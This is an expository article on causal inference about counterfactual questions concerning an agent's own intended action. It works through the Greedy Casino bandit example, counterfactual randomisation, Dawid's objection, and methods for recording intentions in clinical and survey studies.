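# Counterfactual questions about an agent's own choice: recording and randomising the intended action

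## Hidden causes, interventions and counterfactuals

A counterfactual question about an agent's own choice has the form "I am about to do *i*; what would happen if I did *x* instead?" Both actions are open to the agent at that moment, but the agent can carry out only one. For example, a gambler reaching for one slot machine can ask what would happen if they played the one beside it, and a doctor about to prescribe one drug can ask the same about the other. The question belongs mainly to causal inference, the study of how to work out the effects of actions from data, though philosophers who study rational choice have long been interested in it too.

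The question is hard to answer because an agent who intends *i* normally does *i*. A doctor who means to prescribe drug A prescribes it, and nobody sees how that patient would have fared on drug B. Other patients took drug B, but their doctors meant them to have it and may have had reasons. The doctor is asking about a patient who was about to get A but got B. The records contain no such case, and collecting more records of the same kind would not add one.

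The doctor's intention is often related to how the patient will do. Whatever pushed her towards drug A (the patient's age, say, or an impression she couldn't put into words) may also affect how the patient responds to either drug. So how well drug B works in general may differ from how well it would work in the patients she intended to give A. Saying exactly when this matters, and by how much, requires some formal tools.

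### A model with the agent's choice inside it

A structural causal model consists of background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; variables V inside the model; a function for each variable in V that gives its value from its causes; and a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables. Park and Lee (2026) state this standard definition, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*. They consider only models without causal loops, in which the values of the background variables determine the values of all the others. All the randomness in the model therefore comes from U, and a particular value u represents a single case, such as one patient or one gambler on one evening.

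A single decision needs only two equations:

x = f_X(u)

y = f_Y(x, u)

X is the action and Y is the outcome, which in the examples below is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The function f_X is the decision mechanism, which turns the agent's circumstances into an action. Many accounts of decision-making have no such function. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual models of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, leave the action unspecified, for the learner to choose. A structural causal model includes the process that produces the action when nobody intervenes, and without that process we couldn't ask about an agent who was "about to do *i*".

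A hidden common cause, or unobserved confounder, is an unrecorded factor that influences both what the agent intends and how well each action turns out. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) gives a medical example. Physicians prescribe an expensive drug mostly to wealthier patients, who eat better and would have recovered anyway. They tend to withhold it from poorer patients, whose less stable immune systems make a bad reaction more likely. The physicians don't know about these health differences. Comparing recoveries in their files therefore makes the drug look better than it is.

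As in that case, the agent may be unaware of the factor. The 2026 *Introduction* cites neuroscience research by Benjamin Libet and colleagues to support the idea that much of a decision takes place below consciousness. But for the argument, it is enough that a doctor can't list everything that influences her decision, or doesn't know what else those things affect.

### Setting the action from outside

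An intervention, written do(x), sets the action to x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the model, it replaces the equation x = f_X(u) with the constant x and leaves f_Y and P(U) unchanged. The potential outcome Y_x is the outcome that would follow if the agent executed x. For given circumstances u, its value Y_x(u) is the outcome that the altered equations produce, which in this two-equation model is f_Y(x, u).

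The idea has several sources. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee trace the surgery on equations to the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, and potential outcomes to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced them for randomised experiments in 1923. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis analysed counterfactual sentences in terms of possible worlds. Donald Rubin connected potential outcomes with observational studies in 1974.

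The surgery doesn't change u. To answer the agent's question, we can therefore take all the circumstances in which the agent, left to itself, would do *i*, replace the action with x, and compute the outcome. This is not contradictory, even though the agent never does x on its own in those circumstances. The question has a definite meaning once there is a model, but nobody facing a real decision has the model, so the answer has to come from data.

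Three averages are easy to confuse here. All three average the same function, f_Y(x, u), and differ only in the circumstances they cover.

- E[Y | X = x] covers the circumstances in which the agent does x unprompted. Watching agents is enough to estimate it.
- E[Y_x] covers all circumstances, in their natural proportions. A randomised trial estimates it, because a coin that has no connection with u sends a fair sample of circumstances to each action.
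- E[Y_x | X = i] covers the circumstances in which the agent would do *i* unprompted. This is the intention-specific effect, the quantity the agent is asking for, and neither watching nor a randomised trial alone generally supplies it.

(As long as nobody interferes, the intended action and the executed action are the same, so the one letter X can stand for both.)

If no hidden common cause links the action to the outcome, the circumstances in which agents choose x are no different from any others, as far as the outcome goes. All three averages are then equal, and the agent can ignore its own intention. There is also no difficulty when x equals *i*, because E[Y_i | X = i] is just E[Y | X = i], the success rate of agents who did what they meant to do. The difficulty arises only when there is a hidden common cause and x differs from *i*.

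### Three numbers for one treatment

Park and Lee's clinic example shows how much the averages can differ. The background variable U is a patient's age, rescaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the analyst doesn't observe it. Physicians treating a chronic disease give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients (U of 0.8 or more) and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4. A patient on treatment 1 recovers if U is below 0.4 − η, where η is between 0 and 0.4 (here, 0.1).

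Anyone who only observes this clinic will prefer treatment 1. All the patients on treatment 0 are too old to recover on either treatment, so their recovery rate is zero, while the rate on treatment 1 is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. A randomised trial reverses the ranking, with recovery rates of 0.4 on treatment 0 and 0.3 on treatment 1. Park and Lee end their analysis with this reversal, but their equations also determine the answer to the physician's own question. If she is about to give treatment 1, her patient has U below 0.8, and the chance of recovery on treatment 0 instead would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

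Treatment 0 therefore has a success rate of 0, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on which average one means, and all three figures are correct. The trial correctly favours treatment 0 for this physician, since it is never worse than treatment 1 for any patient in the example. But the trial understates her gain from switching (0.1 instead of 0.125), and its averages wrongly suggest that the oldest patients could recover, when neither treatment works for them.

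### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers by what is needed to answer them. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues named this the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*; an older name is the Ladder of Causation. The bottom layer, seeing, includes E[Y | X = x]; the middle layer, doing, includes E[Y_x]; and the top layer, imagining, includes E[Y_x | X = i].

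Someone who knew every counterfactual quantity could work out the result of any trial. They could also work out what plain observation would show, because observation is an empty intervention, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) puts it. The reverse doesn't hold. As the clinic example showed, observation can get the result of a trial backwards. Trial results, in turn, can't determine every counterfactual quantity because, as Pearl explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), researchers can't take the subjects who received a drug and run the experiment again on the same people without it.

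That reason is sound, but it applies to questions about the past. Someone who asks "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" already knows that they took the aspirin and that the headache stopped. An agent who is about to act knows what they intend to do, but hasn't yet acted or seen the outcome, so an experiment might be able to answer their question. An ordinary randomised trial doesn't, because a coin toss overrides the agent's choice and nobody records what the agent intended to do.

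Combining the trial's results with the observational records doesn't generally help either. Bareinboim and colleagues state in the 2026 *Introduction* that, when x differs from *i*, no combination of passive observation and ordinary controlled experiments yields E[Y_x | X = i] without further assumptions about the causal model. They allow one exception, for choices between exactly two actions, but even then both sources are needed, as the next example shows.

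### The Greedy Casino

In the clinic, the trial at least ranked the treatments correctly. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim and colleagues constructed a case, the Greedy Casino, where neither a trial nor observation ranks the options. It is the running example from here on.

A casino is trying out two new slot machines, M1 and M2. By studying its customers it has learned that two things together predict which machine a gambler will choose: whether the gambler is drunk (D = 1) or sober (D = 0), and whether the machine's lights are blinking (B = 1) or not (B = 0). The gamblers don't know that these things steer them. D and B behave like two independent fair coins, so each of the four combinations turns up a quarter of the time. The decision mechanism is

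f_X(B, D) = D XOR B,

where XOR, "exclusive or", gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A result of 0 means M1 and a result of 1 means M2. Sober gamblers thus go to M1 when the lights are steady and to M2 when they blink, and drunk gamblers do the opposite.

The casino then fits the machines with sensors that detect, perfectly for the purposes of the example, whether the player is drunk, and it adjusts the odds to match. A new law obliges it to keep the payout rate at 30 per cent or more. These are the chances of winning that it chooses:

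| Gambler | Lights | Natural choice | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober (D = 0) | Steady (B = 0) | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober (D = 0) | Blinking (B = 1) | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk (D = 1) | Steady (B = 0) | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk (D = 1) | Blinking (B = 1) | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every row, the gambler's natural choice is the machine that pays less. D and B together are the hidden common cause because they affect both the choice and the odds, and nobody outside the casino's management records them.

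Suppose first that someone stands on the casino floor and counts wins. The people playing M1 are sober gamblers facing steady lights and drunk gamblers facing blinking ones, in equal numbers, so

E[Y | X = M1] = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15.

The people playing M2 come from the other two rows, and

E[Y | X = M2] = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15.

The state's inspectors are more careful. They recruit gamblers from the floor, pay each of them to play a machine picked at random, and note the result. Now all four rows contribute equally to each machine:

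E[Y_M1] = (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30

E[Y_M2] = (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.30

The casino passes the inspection exactly at the legal minimum, while its ordinary customers win half as often as the law intends. The inspectors designed their test properly and measured E[Y_x] correctly, but E[Y_x] differs from the average payout to gamblers who choose freely.

A gambler can't use either set of figures alone to choose a machine, because the machines tie at 0.15 in the observed play and at 0.30 in the trial. More data would only confirm the ties. A learner that repeatedly tried both machines but ignored its own inclinations, as standard bandit algorithms do, would learn no more than the inspectors did.

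The exact ties in the first payout table look contrived, so Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl give a second table without them. In it, M1 has the higher payout rate in the observational data (0.40 against 0.15), while M2 has the higher rate in the trial (0.375 against 0.35). These numbers are also invented, so they are not evidence that such casinos or clinics are common, but they show that the difficulty doesn't depend on exact ties.

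The same machines pay out 15 per cent of the time to people who choose them and 30 per cent of the time to people assigned to them by a coin flip. Without a hidden common cause, the two rates would have to agree. To examine whether a gambler could use this difference, the 2015 paper describes an oracle who stops a gambler about to play M1 and asks whether he would do better to follow his inclination or play M2 instead. The gambler has collected payout figures and knows that people who choose M1 win 15 per cent of the time. For M2 he has the inspectors' figure of 30 per cent, but that pools gamblers who were already heading for M2 with gamblers who, like him, were heading for M1.

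## Separating the intended action from the executed action

The inspectors could have split their 30 per cent for M2 by intention if they had recorded which machine each recruit intended to play. The gambler facing the oracle is missing one part of that split. To define it, we need a model in which the same person can intend to play M1 but actually play M2, which a single action variable doesn't allow.

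### One action variable becomes two

Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, define an agent's intent as the action that the decision mechanism produces in the agent's circumstances, before anyone interferes and before the agent carries it out. If I stands for this intended action and X for the executed action, the altered model has three lines:

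I = f_X(U)

X is drawn from π(x | I)

Y = f_Y(X, U)

The functions f_X and f_Y and the distribution P(U) are the same as in the original model, and only the middle line is new. The counterfactual policy π gives the probability of executing each action x when the agent intended *i*.

Observing people and running an ordinary randomised trial both fit this scheme, as Forney and colleagues point out. When gamblers play as they please, π copies the intended action into the executed action. When the inspectors toss a coin to choose the machine, π ignores the intention, but each gambler still has one. The usual surgery for do(x) deletes f_X and with it the intention, whereas the altered model keeps f_X and only stops its output from determining which machine is played.

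Statisticians have drawn the same distinction with graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, represent an intervention by splitting the node for the action in half. One half keeps the incoming arrows and holds the value the action would naturally have taken. The other half keeps the outgoing arrows and holds the value the experimenter assigns. Richardson and Robins imagine someone observing the natural value and overriding it an instant later, before it has had any effects. A counterfactual policy adds an arrow from the natural half to the assigned half, so the assigned value can depend on the natural one.

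### Why the policy is not circular

The policy π takes the agent's natural choice as its input and returns the action that an intervention sets. Bareinboim and colleagues explain in the 2026 *Introduction* that these are different variables with the same possible values. They make this distinction to address the worry that the action determines itself, since "play the machine you are not about to play" can sound similar to "this sentence is false".

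We can also see this from the order of events. The circumstances determine the intention, the intention (perhaps together with a coin flip) determines the executed action, and the executed action and the circumstances determine the outcome. No arrow leads from X back to I, so no value depends on itself and we can compute the values in order. A gambler who intends to play M1 and follows the reversing rule plays M2, and the process stops there. To get a paradox, we would have to feed M2 back into the model as a new intention and apply the rule again.

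Equation 348 in the *Introduction*, which defines the altered model for a single decision, has a misprint. It puts the intended action inside f_Y where the executed action should be. Taken literally, the equation would make the executed action irrelevant, and every policy would pay 0.15 at the casino. The worked casino example and the version for sequences of decisions both correctly use the executed action in f_Y.

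### The two averages are equal

The altered model is only useful if it answers the question that the agent asked about the original one. The claim is that

E[Y | X = x, I = i] in the altered model = E[Y_x | X = i] in the original model.

The left-hand side is the average outcome among people who intended *i* and did *x*, which anyone with records of intentions, actions and outcomes could calculate. The right-hand side is the intention-specific effect, which seemed to require a person to take two incompatible actions.

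To prove the claim, start with what we learn about the circumstances u when we find out that someone intended *i* and executed x. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(u | I = i, X = x) = P(u) · 1[f_X(u) = i] · π(x | i) / (P(I = i) · π(x | i)),

where 1[f_X(u) = i] equals 1 if the circumstances u lead to the intention *i*, and 0 otherwise. The factor π(x | i) appears above and below the line, so it cancels:

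P(u | I = i, X = x) = P(u | f_X(u) = i).

Once we know the intention, then, the executed action carries no further information about the circumstances. If we average the outcome over those circumstances, we get

E[Y | X = x, I = i] = Σ_u f_Y(x, u) · P(u | f_X(u) = i).

In the original model, X = i holds in exactly the circumstances where f_X(u) = i, and the potential outcome Y_x(u) is f_Y(x, u). E[Y_x | X = i] is therefore the same sum, which proves the claim. If the circumstances vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Bareinboim and colleagues state the result as a lemma for sequences of decisions, where the agent also observes a state before each choice.

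The cancellation works because π depends only on the intention. If an attendant at the casino replaced the coin, sending drunk gamblers who intended M1 to M2 and leaving the sober ones alone, the executed action would reveal who was drunk. Those who intended M1 and played M2 would all be drunk gamblers facing blinking lights. They would win 40 per cent of the time, which is not the average win rate at M2 for everyone who intended M1.

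### The casino's intention-specific effects

By the casino's payout table, the two equally common kinds of gambler heading for M1 would win on M2 with chances of 0.50 (sober, steady lights) and 0.40 (drunk, blinking lights), so

E[Y_M2 | X = M1] = (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45.

The two kinds of gambler who intend to play M2 also have chances of 0.50 and 0.40 of winning on M1, which again average 0.45. When gamblers play the machine they intended to, their chance of winning is still 0.15, as an observer on the casino floor would find.

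| Intended machine | Chance of winning if executed action is M1 | Chance of winning if executed action is M2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| M2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Following the intention pays 0.15 and reversing it pays 0.45, whichever machine the gambler intended to play. The machines looked identical to the observer and the inspectors, but for a gambler who takes his own intention into account, one machine pays three times as much as the other.

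The average payout of any policy follows from these four numbers. It is the sum, over all pairs, of P(I = i) · π(x | i) · E[Y_x | X = i]. Copying the intention gives 0.15, tossing a coin gives 0.30 and reversing the intention gives 0.45. (The *Introduction* has another slip here: it compares the 0.45 with a payout of 0.15 for setting the machine from outside, but the trial figure is 0.30.)

### When the conditions fail

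The proof assumes the equations of the altered model. Whether those equations describe a real gambler who is stopped and questioned depends on three conditions.

**Recording the intended action must not change f_X or U.** Suppose that questioning changes f_X, so that drunk gamblers choose as sober ones do and everyone says M1 when the lights are steady and M2 when they blink. The sensors still detect who is drunk, so the payouts stay the same. But the gamblers who say "M1" are now all those facing steady lights, drunk or sober, and they win 25 per cent of the time on M1 and 35 per cent on M2. These averages are correct for that group, but not for the gamblers who would have played M1 if they had not been questioned. If questioning sobered people up, it would change U, so the sensors would detect this and the odds would change too.

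**The intention must affect the outcome only through the executed action.** Suppose the casino installs a camera that tracks where gamblers are walking, and each machine takes 0.10 off the chance of winning for anybody who was heading for the other one. A gambler who reverses his intention then wins 35 per cent of the time. In the original model, the action is a single variable, so setting it to M2 sets it everywhere, including in the camera's records. The answer there is still 0.45, so the two sides of the identity differ. The experiment's answer is still useful, since a gambler who is about to change direction under the camera really will win 35 per cent of the time. But that is the chance of winning after a change of direction, and the original model has no variable for that change. The same problem arises when a doctor who has switched drugs follows up the patient less carefully because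 she never believed in the second drug.

**Every pair (i, x) must be able to occur.** The proof divides by P(I = i) · π(x | i), which must not be zero. If a hospital lets a coin replace drug A with drug B but never the reverse, it will learn how patients do on B when their doctors intended A, but it can't learn how patients would do on A when their doctors intended B, however many patients it treats. If no doctor ever intends B, E[Y_A | X = B] is undefined even in the original model, because there are no patients to average over.

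### With two actions, algebra is enough

The gambler facing the oracle could have worked out the 0.45 without any record of intentions. As Forney and colleagues write it, the result of a trial is a weighted average over the people who would have chosen each action:

E[Y_x] = Σ_i P(X = i) · E[Y_x | X = i].

For M2, the left-hand side is the inspectors' 0.30. Half the gamblers naturally choose M2, and they win on it 15 per cent of the time. If q is the unknown payout on M2 for gamblers who were heading for M1, then

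0.30 = 0.5(0.15) + 0.5q,

so q = 0.45. The calculation for M1 is identical.

The method also works without the ties in the casino example. In the second payout table from 2015, where one machine does better in the observational data and the other does better in the trial, the same equation gives 0.60 for gamblers who intended to play M1 but play M2, and 0.30 for those who intended to play M2 but play M1. Both groups would gain by switching, so neither "always play M1" nor "always play M2" is the best advice. In the clinic example, a physician about to give treatment 1 can solve 0.4 = 0.2(0) + 0.8q to get q = 0.5, which previously required knowing how recovery depends on age.

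The two sources must describe the same population, and here they did, because the inspectors recruited their subjects from the casino floor. If they had used their own staff instead, the 0.30 might have been an average over a different mix of sober and drunk players, and subtracting the floor figures from it would have been meaningless.

### Why the algebra fails with three or more actions

With K actions, there are K² pairs of an intended and an executed action. Observing the agent gives data on the K pairs in which the two match, and a trial gives one equation for each action.

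| Number of actions | Pairs | Known from watching | Still unknown | Equations from a trial | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| K | K² | K | K(K − 1) | K | K(K − 2) |

Each equation involves only one executed action and contains K − 1 unknowns. With two actions, each equation has one unknown, which we can solve for. With three actions, each equation has two unknowns, and the trial gives only their weighted sum.

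Forney and colleagues show why this matters with a larger casino example. It has four machines, numbered 0 to 3, and a gambler's natural choice is machine B + 2D, where B again records whether the lights are blinking and D whether the gambler is drunk. On every machine, gamblers who choose freely win 20 per cent of the time and gamblers assigned at random win 40 per cent of the time. All four intentions are equally common, so the three unknown win rates on each machine, for gamblers who intended to play a different one, must add up to 1.40, an average of about 47 per cent. Gamblers who depart from their intention therefore do much better on average than gamblers who follow it.

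But a gambler can't tell from these figures which machine to play instead. In the actual payout table, someone heading for machine 0 would win 60 per cent of the time on machine 1, 50 per cent on machine 2 and 30 per cent on machine 3. For someone heading for machine 2, the chances are 30 per cent on machine 1 and 60 per cent on machine 3. If the two groups swapped figures on machines 1 and 3, the best alternative for someone heading for machine 0 would be machine 3 instead of machine 1. Yet every sum would stay the same, so no amount of watching or ordinary randomising could distinguish that casino from the actual one.

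Someone who recorded intentions before randomising could distinguish them immediately by comparing gamblers who intended to play machine 0 but were assigned machine 1 with those who were assigned machine 3 instead. Forney and colleagues prove that this works for any number of actions. They note that researchers previously thought the quantity could be computed only for two-way choices, or when measured variables accounted for the confounding. Forney's doctoral thesis, *A Framework for Empirical Counterfactuals, or For All Intents, a Purpose*, describes the method as giving strictly more information than standard randomisation. This is easy to verify, since discarding the column of intentions leaves the results of an ordinary trial.

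### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid objected to counterfactual reasoning in general well before this work. He argued in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000) that nobody can observe counterfactual quantities or check the assumptions people make about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Pearl (2000) replied in a published comment that counterfactuals have as clear an empirical content as scientific laws. This defends counterfactuals in general without showing how to measure a particular one.

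Pearl and Ilya Shpitser later described the practical difficulty in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012). When an action contradicts the evidence, no experiment can reproduce both. E[Y_x | X = i] seems to be such a case, because it combines the evidence that the agent did *i* with the action *x*.

Splitting the variable removes the contradiction, because one person can intend *i* and execute *x* on the same occasion, with a single observable outcome. A counterfactual distribution is realisable if a physical experiment can draw samples from it. Following earlier work by Raghavan and Bareinboim, Park and Lee separate this question from whether the counterfactual is well defined. The experiment has to change the value that some of the action's effects receive while the others still receive the original. In the casino, the slot machine receives the new value and the notebook receives the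 original one.

So for the intention-specific effect, the construction meets Dawid's demand for something observable. It meets the demand on his own terms, without showing that unobservable quantities are acceptable after all. His later work supports this reading. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), he considers a person who is thinking of taking aspirin and who resembles the people in the data who took it. He defines the effect of aspirin on such people without using potential outcomes, and for a treatment that one either takes or doesn't, he gives the formula

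effect = (average outcome when people choose freely − average outcome when treatment is withheld) / P(people choose treatment).

If playing M2 is the treatment and playing M1 is no treatment, this formula gives (0.15 − 0.30) / 0.5 = −0.30, which is the difference between the 0.15 and the 0.45 above. The formula comes from the best-known critic of counterfactuals, and it uses the same algebra as the two-action case.

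Dawid went further in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), which includes explicit "intention to treat" variables. The executed treatment matches the intended one unless an intervention sets it regardless of the intention. Richardson and Robins, who work with potential outcomes, welcome the change and regard such variables as necessary for expressing the effect of treatment on the treated. Researchers who disagree about the foundations therefore use much the same pair of variables.

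The other half of the objection, that nobody can check the assumptions, can be answered only partly. If recording the intention changes nothing else, people who intended M1 and then played it should win as often as people who play M1 unprompted. The questioned gamblers who started choosing as if sober would fail this test, because they would win at a rate of 0.25 instead of 0.15. A second test is whether the payouts on each machine, averaged over the recorded intentions, match the trial's result. The camera that penalises a change of direction still passes both tests, because it affects the inspectors' subjects in the same way. With three or more actions, errors in the mismatched pairs can also cancel out in the average. An analyst therefore still has to justify some of the conditions using knowledge of how the outcome comes about.

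Dawid's objection still applies fully to questions about both outcomes of the same person. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) divides possible sources of information into experiments someone could run and assumptions someone could adopt. It counts the joint probability of Y_x and Y_x' as an assumption, because no trial can measure it. We know that, of the gamblers who were heading for M1, 15 per cent would win on M1 and 45 per cent would win on M2. But the share who would lose on M1 and win on M2 could be anything from 30 to 45 per cent. It is 30 per cent if one random number determines the result on both machines, and about 38 per cent if each machine draws its own number. Every experiment, including one that records intentions, would give the same results in both cases.

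The gambler about to play doesn't need this share, because he can choose by comparing 0.15 with 0.45. It matters to a gambler who has already lost on M1 and wants to know whether he would have won on M2. The chance that he would have is between 35 and 53 per cent, and recording more intentions wouldn't narrow that range.

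## Recording the intended action

The comparison of 0.15 with 0.45 assumes that somebody recorded every gambler's intention correctly. A record of an intention is a measurement, so it can be wrong. Let R be the recorded intention, as distinct from I, the intention that the decision mechanism actually produced.

Suppose that a fraction e of the casino's records are wrong and that the errors are unrelated to anything else. Of the gamblers with R = M1, a fraction e were really heading for M2. When a coin sends members of this group to M1, they win at a rate of

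(1 − e)(0.15) + e(0.45) = 0.15 + 0.30e,

and when it sends them to M2, they win at a rate of 0.45 − 0.30e. An error rate of 10 per cent turns 0.15 and 0.45 into 0.18 and 0.42. At 50 per cent the record is worthless, both figures are 0.30, and the experiment has become the inspectors' trial again. Random errors thus make the two machines look more alike than they are, although reversing still looks better as long as fewer than half the records are wrong. Errors that depend on the hidden common cause are harder to deal with, because they can push the figures in either direction.

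### Stopping the agent before it acts

The oracle in the casino story would record the gambler's intended action by interrupting him. Bareinboim and colleagues describe the general procedure as interrupting an agent before it carries out its choice, taking that choice as its intention, and only then letting it deliberate and act. The gambler doesn't have to describe his preferences or predict his own behaviour.

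They tested the idea in simulations, averaging over 1,000 rounds of 1,000 plays each. The program computed each gambler's intention from the equation for D and B and gave it to the learning algorithm without error. The simulations therefore show how useful a perfect record would be, but not how hard it is to get one. Forney later included experiments with human subjects in *A Framework for Empirical Counterfactuals, or For All Intents, a Purpose*.

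On a real casino floor, the interruption would be hard to time. A gambler crossing the room towards M1 may be on his way to the bar, so interrupting him then would record only a guess about his intended action. Once he has started to pull the lever, it may be too late to stop him. The oracle has to interrupt after the choice is settled but while the action can still be prevented. That interval may be short, and for some quick actions it may not exist.

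A machine could react faster than an oracle. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, imagines a driver, Doc, and a computer in the steering wheel, Rob. Rob senses which way Doc is turning and controls where the car goes. Sometimes it allows the turn and sometimes it changes it. A log of the direction Doc chose, the direction the car took and any crashes would therefore contain all the data needed for the altered model, without Doc having to answer any questions. Skalnes assumes that Rob senses the decision accurately and that the road conditions don't change in the time it takes to intervene, but offers no data on how well either assumption would hold.

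The example also extends to an agent who makes several decisions in a row. Suppose Doc first sets the turn signal and then turns the wheel, and Rob can override both. If Rob switches the signal from left to right, Doc makes his next movement of the wheel with the signal on the wrong side. Rob can still record that movement accurately, but it reflects what Doc intends after one override, which may differ from what he would have intended without interference. Skalnes shows that, for drivers who would naturally have taken a particular pair of actions, counting crashes in such a log doesn't generally estimate the outcome of changing both, and leaves open whether another method could. Only the first intention of an interrupted agent is certain to avoid this problem.

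### Asking clinicians what they would prescribe

In medicine, researchers can record the intended action by asking clinicians who have no role in the treatment. Forney and Bareinboim (2018), in *Counterfactual Randomization*, propose adding this step to an ordinary randomised trial. The researchers show each participant's pre-treatment details to clinicians who normally treat such patients, and each clinician names the drug they would have prescribed. The trial otherwise runs as usual, and afterwards the researchers can compare patients who received the drug a clinician intended with patients who received a different one.

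The clinicians must not know which drug the patient received, how the patient did, or what the other clinicians answered. A clinician who knew that a patient had recovered on drug B might be more likely to say she would have chosen B, and the record would then depend partly on the outcome.

If these conditions hold, the researchers can collect the intentions before or after the trial, because the drug a patient received can't change what a clinician would have prescribed beforehand. They could add intentions to the data from a trial that ended years ago, but they would need to consider whether clinicians' prescribing rules have changed since then.

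A more basic problem is that a file may leave out what influences the clinician in person. In Forney and Bareinboim's example, a trial has found that two drugs each cure 70 per cent of patients. One physician chooses between them according to how wealthy the patient appears and whether the patient has asked for a drug they saw advertised. If the file doesn't mention the patient's request, she can't apply her usual rule. She can still name a drug, perhaps confidently, but her answer comes from a different decision mechanism.

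The example of the two physicians also shows that an intention belongs to a particular decision-maker. The first physician's patients recover 70 per cent of the time on both drugs, while the second's recover 75 per cent of the time on one and 60 per cent on the other. So even a perfect record of one physician's intentions would be the wrong record for the other's patients. Forney and Bareinboim suggest grouping clinicians whose answers agree across many patients, on the assumption that they decide the same way.

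Grouping also reduces the effect of random errors. In their simulations, every clinician made random errors 4 per cent of the time, and the algorithm took the most common answer in each group. If three clinicians with the same decision mechanism each err independently 4 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be wrong in less than half a per cent of cases. Voting does not correct an error that all three share, such as one caused by information missing from the file.

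### Stated preferences and actual choices

The simplest method is to ask participants before treatment which option they would choose, as researchers do in patient preference trials. Many of these trials can't be used to estimate intention-specific effects. In a common clinical version, researchers randomise only patients who have no preference, so nobody who intended one treatment ever receives the other.

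Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, propose a design that can also measure how far people's stated choices differ from their actual ones. They tried it in June 2014 on 3,023 American adults. Early in a survey, they asked each person which of four television programmes they would choose to watch: a political show on MSNBC, a political show on Fox News, a cooking programme, or *Dirty Jobs*. After some unrelated questions, they divided the participants into two groups by coin toss. One group watched a programme that the researchers assigned at random. The other group chose again from the same list and watched what they chose.

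The analysis treated the two entertainment shows as one category and divided the political shows into those on the viewer's own side and those on the opposing side. Fox News counted as the Republican side and MSNBC as the Democratic side. The analysis excluded people who supported neither party. Among those who chose for themselves, 91 per cent of the people who had said they would watch entertainment did so, compared with 83 per cent for political shows on the viewer's own side and 78 per cent for those on the opposing side. Overall, 87 per cent chose the category they had named.

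Most of this switching did not show up in the totals, so an analyst who had only those could have concluded that people do what they say they will. In the whole sample, 31 per cent named a show on their own side, 12 per cent named one on the opposing side, and 56 per cent named entertainment. The shares who actually chose each category were 29, 13 and 58 per cent.

Knox and colleagues also found that the mismatches were related to the outcome. After the programme, they combined viewers' ratings of the clip into an index from 0 to 1. Viewers who had named and then chosen a show on their own side had an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for those who had named entertainment but then chosen a show on their own side. The simple formula for random errors therefore doesn't apply.

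Knox and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect of the opposing side's programme on people who would really choose it. Among people who said they would choose it and whom the researchers then assigned to a programme, ratings averaged 0.54 for the opposing show and 0.63 for entertainment, a statistically significant difference. Whether this means that even people who would choose the opposing side's programme react to it worse than to entertainment depends on whether those who said they would choose it really would.

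They therefore worked out the range of effects consistent with the data. They could tell from the free-choice group how many people with a given stated preference would switch, but not which members of the assigned group were the switchers. They got upper and lower limits on the effect by assuming the most favourable and the least favourable reactions for the switchers. For people who would really choose the opposing side, the range included both positive and negative effects, so they couldn't determine even the direction of the effect.

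These limits can be too cautious, since they allow for the worst possible errors. Knox and colleagues also asked how large the errors would have to be to overturn the result. They let the average rating among people who state a preference differ by up to a set amount from the average among people who act on it. Allowing a difference of 0.03 was enough to make the negative effect statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data implied that the largest real difference was between 0.02 and 0.18. The finding therefore depended on the statements being almost as accurate as the data allowed.

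With only two options, researchers don't need to record the intended action. Knox and colleagues confirm that a randomised group and a group that chooses freely are then enough, by the same algebra that produced the gambler's 0.45.

The 87 per cent figure measures how often people's answers to a hypothetical question matched their later choices, with other questions asked in between. It doesn't estimate how well the oracle would do with a gambler whose hand is already on the lever. It also doesn't distinguish people who misjudged what they wanted from people who changed their minds before choosing.

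### When asking changes the choice

Asking someone what they are about to do can change what they do. A person who has just named the cooking programme may stick with it to be consistent, or may start to wonder whether they should watch the news instead.

Knox and colleagues put demographic questions and unrelated psychology experiments between the statement and the choice so that the statement would influence the choice less. This precaution is sensible, but a longer gap also gives people more time to change their minds for other reasons. The survey asked everyone for their preference, including those who later chose freely, so it can't show what people would have chosen if nobody had asked them. If some participants stuck to their first answer to look consistent, the 87 per cent overstates how well statements predict unprompted choices.

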